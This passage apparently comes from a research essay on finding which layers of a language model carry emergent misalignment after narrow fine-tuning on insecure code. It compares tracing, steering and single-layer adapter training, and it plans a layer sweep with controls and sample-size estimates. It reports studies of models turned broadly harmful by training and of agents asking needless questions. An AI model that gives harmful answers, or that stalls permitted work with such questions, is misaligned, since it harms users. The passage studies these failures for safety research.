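Activation patching would also point to layer 3. Replacing the residual stream after layer 3 with the original model's would stop the harmful answers, even though training never changed layer 3. Deleting a layer's adapter and replacing its activations are therefore different tests.

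Deleting one adapter at a time can also mislead. If layer 1 had also learned to add 1 to u, v would reach 6. Deleting either adapter would leave v at 3, and the answers would still be harmful, so an experimenter would conclude that neither layer mattered.

### When tracing failed to predict the best layer to edit

The best-known real case of such a disagreement concerns facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Earlier researchers located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the words "Space Needle", which in one example cut the model's probability of answering "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the clean activations at a few adjacent layers and measured the tracing effect, the fraction of the lost probability that came back. If the probability rose to 0.462, the tracing effect at those layers would be one half.

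They used the results to choose which layer to edit with ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by making a rank-1 change to one MLP down-projection. A merged rank-1 adapter makes the same kind of change. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried to replace each with a falsehood at nine layers. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to overwrite there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

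The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The first figure probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer tested and the rest, since ROME achieved over 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every other layer. Such uniformly high scores also leave little variation for tracing to predict.

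That cannot be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and several other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Layer choice explained less of the variation in these tests, 58.5 per cent on average, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They studied only short factual prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a behaviour as broad as misalignment. But it shows that a layer can be a good place to change a behaviour even if the model didn't originally produce the behaviour there.

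#### Random locations can work as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) is the closest follow-up to single-layer fine-tuning. It studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had steered the model by adding fixed vectors to the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. With this method, steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random ones.

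Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with rank-1 adapters trained to make the model prefer true answers. Training only the chosen heads now worked about as well as training all of them, but so did training many random sets of 16. The chosen heads' earlier advantage had come from how the vectors were calculated, since the same activations were used to choose the heads and calculate the vectors.

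They also trained adapters on 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five worked as well as training all the heads, and truthfulness was not especially easy to read from any of the five. If the sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model would work equally well, so success at one head does not show that the head is unique. The other 19 did worse, so the choice of head still matters.

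#### Evidence since then

Tracing sometimes agrees with editing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing and editing success across the layers of one model, LLaDA. The correlation was only 0.33 in another, Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. These figures compare whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts at the same layer, so even 0.98 does not contradict their findings.

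In most of this research, nobody knows where the information is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this in *LACUNA* by choosing which weights would store it. They trained models on the personal details of invented people and allowed each group of profiles to change only a random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then applied methods for making a model forget, and scored how well each method's changes matched the chosen weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

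For email addresses in the smaller model, one leading method scored 0.515, while a method given the correct weights scored 0.915. The first method suppressed the addresses almost as well as the second, but it had not hit the right weights, and more of the addresses came back after further training on other profiles. For phone and licence numbers, the two methods held up equally well.

A behaviour can disappear even if an intervention misses the weights that store it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposed that lasting edits should target the layers where a model looks up facts, because information left in the residual stream might be recoverable another way.

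The most direct comparison of reading, steering and training is *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), which studied AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, a user might ask the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent would ask which draft, although there was only one. In each of five models, the study found a layer where moving the activation along one direction turned between 72 and 100 per cent of these questions into actions. This layer was between 55 and 81 per cent of the way up, depending on the model.

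The activations also showed whether the request was really ambiguous. In four of the models, this reading was correct even when the agent asked its needless question. Zavattari and colleagues changed the reading in two of those models, and the agent's behaviour hardly changed, so the information had almost no effect on the decision.

Zavattari and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters only in the layers around the one where steering worked, and compared them with all-layer adapters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted version met every criterion set in advance on three seeds, while the all-layer version made the model stop asking some questions that it should have asked. The restricted version failed in three other models, and in a fifth its success depended on the seed. The researchers wrote down two successive rules for predicting which models would benefit, and both predictions failed. Developers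 therefore cannot yet decide which layers to train just by finding one where steering works.

### Best layers as a share of depth

The single-layer studies of narrow fine-tuning have found their best results at very different depths.

| Behaviour | Model | Best layer | Share of depth | Rank | Layers reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden function 3x + 2 | Gemma 3 12B | 2 of 48 | 4% | 64 | Many |
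| Describing its code as insecure | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6 of 64 | 9% | 1 | Only the best |
| Hidden city, Tokyo | Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 48 | 31% | 64 | Many |
| Risky choices | Gemma 3 12B | 22 of 48 | 46% | 64 | Many |
| Misalignment from insecure code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21 and 41 of 64 | 33% and 64% | 4 and 32 | Four |

The three Gemma results, from Wang and colleagues, show that the best layer depends on the behaviour. The table cannot show how much it also depends on the model, because no behaviour in the table was tested on more than one model.

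Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, separated the effect of the task from the effect of the model. They taught five kinds of task to five models, placing adapters in an early, middle or late quarter of the layers, or in all of them. They measured how well each model learned the task, how well the learning transferred to new cases, and whether the model refrained from using it where it did not apply. The kind of task explained 25.0 per cent of the variation in these results, and the choice of model 34.2 per cent. The best layer in one model may therefore be a poor guide to the best layer in another.

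One of their tasks, attaching a meaning to a made-up word, resembles the hidden-function task. It too was easiest to learn in the early layers, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.2 per cent. But transfer was about 41 per cent with early adapters and 85 per cent with adapters in every layer, whereas in Gemma it was the all-layer adapters that failed. Both models seem to learn this kind of task best in the early layers, but early-layer training did better than all-layer training only in Gemma.

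#### The two insecure-code results

The two results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B use the same training task, but the misalignment runs did not include layer 6. The results therefore do not establish that the narrow change, which the model can describe, belongs in layer 6 while the broad misalignment arises much higher up.

Layer 6 may not be special for self-description either. It may only have suited the learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, which Bozoukov and colleagues kept from their all-layer runs when they trained the single-layer adapters. To settle most of this, one could train adapters in layers 6, 21 and 41 with the same settings and test each for both behaviours.

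The best layer for learning insecure code may not be the one that spreads the behaviour most. When Ramnauth and Scassellati trained Llama to give a certain response only under certain conditions, late layers were best for learning the response, at 93.1 per cent. Middle layers were better at withholding it when the conditions did not apply, at 85.8 per cent compared with about 64 per cent for late layers. All five models showed this advantage for middle layers. The same split might apply to emergent misalignment, which is also a failure to confine a learned behaviour to its proper context.

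### Designing an adequate sweep

A sweep for emergent misalignment should cover every layer, because the range of layers that works may be as narrow as it was for Tokyo. It should also include several ranks, such as 1, 8 and 32, because a layer that does badly at rank 1 may only need more directions. Each combination of layer and rank needs several seeds.

The experimenter should tune the learning rate separately for each layer. Wang and Veitch used a rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ for all the heads together and one 20 times as high for a single head. If they had used the same rate for both, they might have concluded that single heads were too weak. The experimenter should choose the rate that gives the lowest loss on unseen examples of the training task. Choosing the rate that gives the most misalignment would favour layers whose results vary most by chance.

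Late layers may do worse even when the learning rate is tuned for them. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each range of layers it adapted, and the later ranges still did worse than the others, sometimes worse than the model before fine-tuning.

#### Comparing layers fairly

A late layer such as 51 may cause less misalignment only because its adapter has learned less of the training task. To rule this out, the experimenter can save each model at many points during training and compare the layers at the same loss on unseen insecure code.

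Two layers may reach the same loss through weight updates of very different sizes. A second comparison should therefore hold the size of the update constant, measured as the norm of (α/r)BA (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If layer 51 needs an update three times as large as another layer does to produce the same misalignment, the model is less sensitive to changes at layer 51. The norm of the residual stream also varies with depth, so it would help to record the size of the adapter's output relative to the stream.

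Comparing layers at equal loss and at equal update size may give different results, so the experimenter should report both. A layer that causes more misalignment in both comparisons is a much stronger candidate than one that does so in only one.

Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two further versions of their experiment to allow for the extra parameters in all-layer adapters. One raised the rank from 8 to 32 in the eight layers of a single range, and the other lowered it to 2 across all 32 layers. The main patterns from the original experiment largely held.

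#### Controls and removal tests

Every layer needs its own control adapter trained on secure code, because an adapter can damage a model more in some layers than in others, and the experimenter should not count that damage as misalignment. The experimenter should measure both the narrow behaviour (writing insecure code) and the broad one (giving harmful answers to unrelated questions).

To find which layers a model trained with adapters on every layer uses, the experimenter can delete the adapters from one layer at a time, then from groups of layers. These tests require new answers from the model but no further training. A stricter test freezes one layer from the start and trains all the others. If deleting a layer's adapter removes the misalignment but freezing that layer does not prevent it, the first model used that layer, but training can produce the misalignment without changing it.

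A planted control like *LACUNA*'s would show whether the methods for locating a change can be trusted. An experimenter could train an adapter in layer 20 only, merge it into the weights, and give the model to a colleague who doesn't know which layer changed. If the colleague's tracing method points to layer 30, its results on models trained in all layers also call for caution. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted information over random weights in nearly all the layers, so their test does not cover a change confined to one layer.

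The full design, with 64 layers, three ranks, five learning rates and three seeds, takes 2,880 training runs before any controls. A smaller version could begin with every layer at one rank, three learning rates and one seed, for 192 runs. The experimenter could then train 12 of those layers, including some of the worst, at three ranks with five new seeds each, for another 180 runs. Scoring these on new questions would help avoid selection bias.

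### How many answers a sweep needs

To compare the misalignment rates of two models, p₁ and p₂, an experimenter needs roughly this many answers from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 2 and 4 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 answers from each model. For 10 and 20 per cent it gives about 200. The smaller sample is a good reason to run sweeps on a dataset that causes a lot of misalignment, such as bad medical advice, before trying insecure code.

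Those figures are for a single comparison. If none of 64 layers differed from the control, testing each at the 5 per cent level would still produce about three false positives on average. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of comparisons, so detecting the same difference takes more answers.

| Comparison | Answers per model, 2% against 4% | Answers per model, 10% against 20% |
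|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 1,140 | 200 |
| Each of 64 layers against a control | 2,560 | 440 |
| Every pair among 64 layers | 3,700 | 640 |

#### Answers to the same question

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. With m answers to each question, the required number grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

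If both models answer the same questions, ρ depends on how much the difference between them varies from question to question. ρ is 0 if the difference is the same for every question.

Haseeb and Tahir allowed for this when they restored attention heads in their misaligned models. They had 16 answers to each of nine questions and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. By a rough calculation, their intervals for the drop in misalignment are 2 to 24 per cent wider than they would be if the answers were independent. The 24 per cent increase implies a factor of about 1.5 and a ρ between 0.03 and 0.04. Their misalignment rates were much higher than 2 per cent, so ρ could be quite different in a sweep on insecure code.

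With ρ at 0.03 and 20 answers to each question, the factor is 1.57. Distinguishing 2 per cent from 4 per cent would take about 1,790 answers per model, spread over 90 questions. The usual eight questions could never be enough, because any number of answers to them would be equivalent to at most 8/0.03, or about 267, independent answers.

#### Variation between training runs

Collecting more answers from a trained model cannot make up for too few seeds, because it only makes the estimate for that model more precise. It doesn't show whether training the same layer again would give the same result. Epifano's three runs on medical advice had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point difference between layers takes five or six seeds per layer, even with unlimited answers. If the standard deviation were 2 points, it would take about 17.

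### What the possible results would mean

An adequate sweep could show whether the change is in a single layer, in a band of layers, or spread across the network, because the tests would give different results in each case.

| Test | One site | A band of layers | A distributed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one layer at a time | One layer stands out, at equal loss and at equal update size | A continuous range of layers works | No layer comes close to all-layer training |
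| Delete one layer's adapters from an all-layer model | Misalignment disappears at one layer only | Little effect at any layer | Little effect at any layer |
| Delete the adapters from several adjacent layers | Misalignment disappears if the site is among them | It disappears if they cover the band | It falls with the number of layers, wherever they are |
| Freeze the suspected layers and train the rest | Little or no misalignment | Little or no misalignment | Misalignment still appears |

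*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) illustrates a distributed change on an ordinary task, following instructions in Chinese. Adapters in 12 well-chosen layers out of 36 gave a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 25 per cent lower than adapters in 12 random layers. The reported difference of 4.10 implies a perplexity of about 12.3 for the well-chosen layers, more than twice the 5.75 achieved with adapters in all 36. The 12-layer versions had about a third as many adapter parameters and no separate tuning, which may account for some of the gap with the 36-layer version.

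Many layers might each be able to produce misalignment when trained alone, as layers 21 and 41 did in the insecure-code runs, while training all layers together might use only a few.

A developer who wants to repair such a model would learn more from the deletion tests than from single-layer training. For a developer who wants to prevent misalignment, the freezing test matters more, because training may still produce it in another way, as happened with BLOCK-EM.
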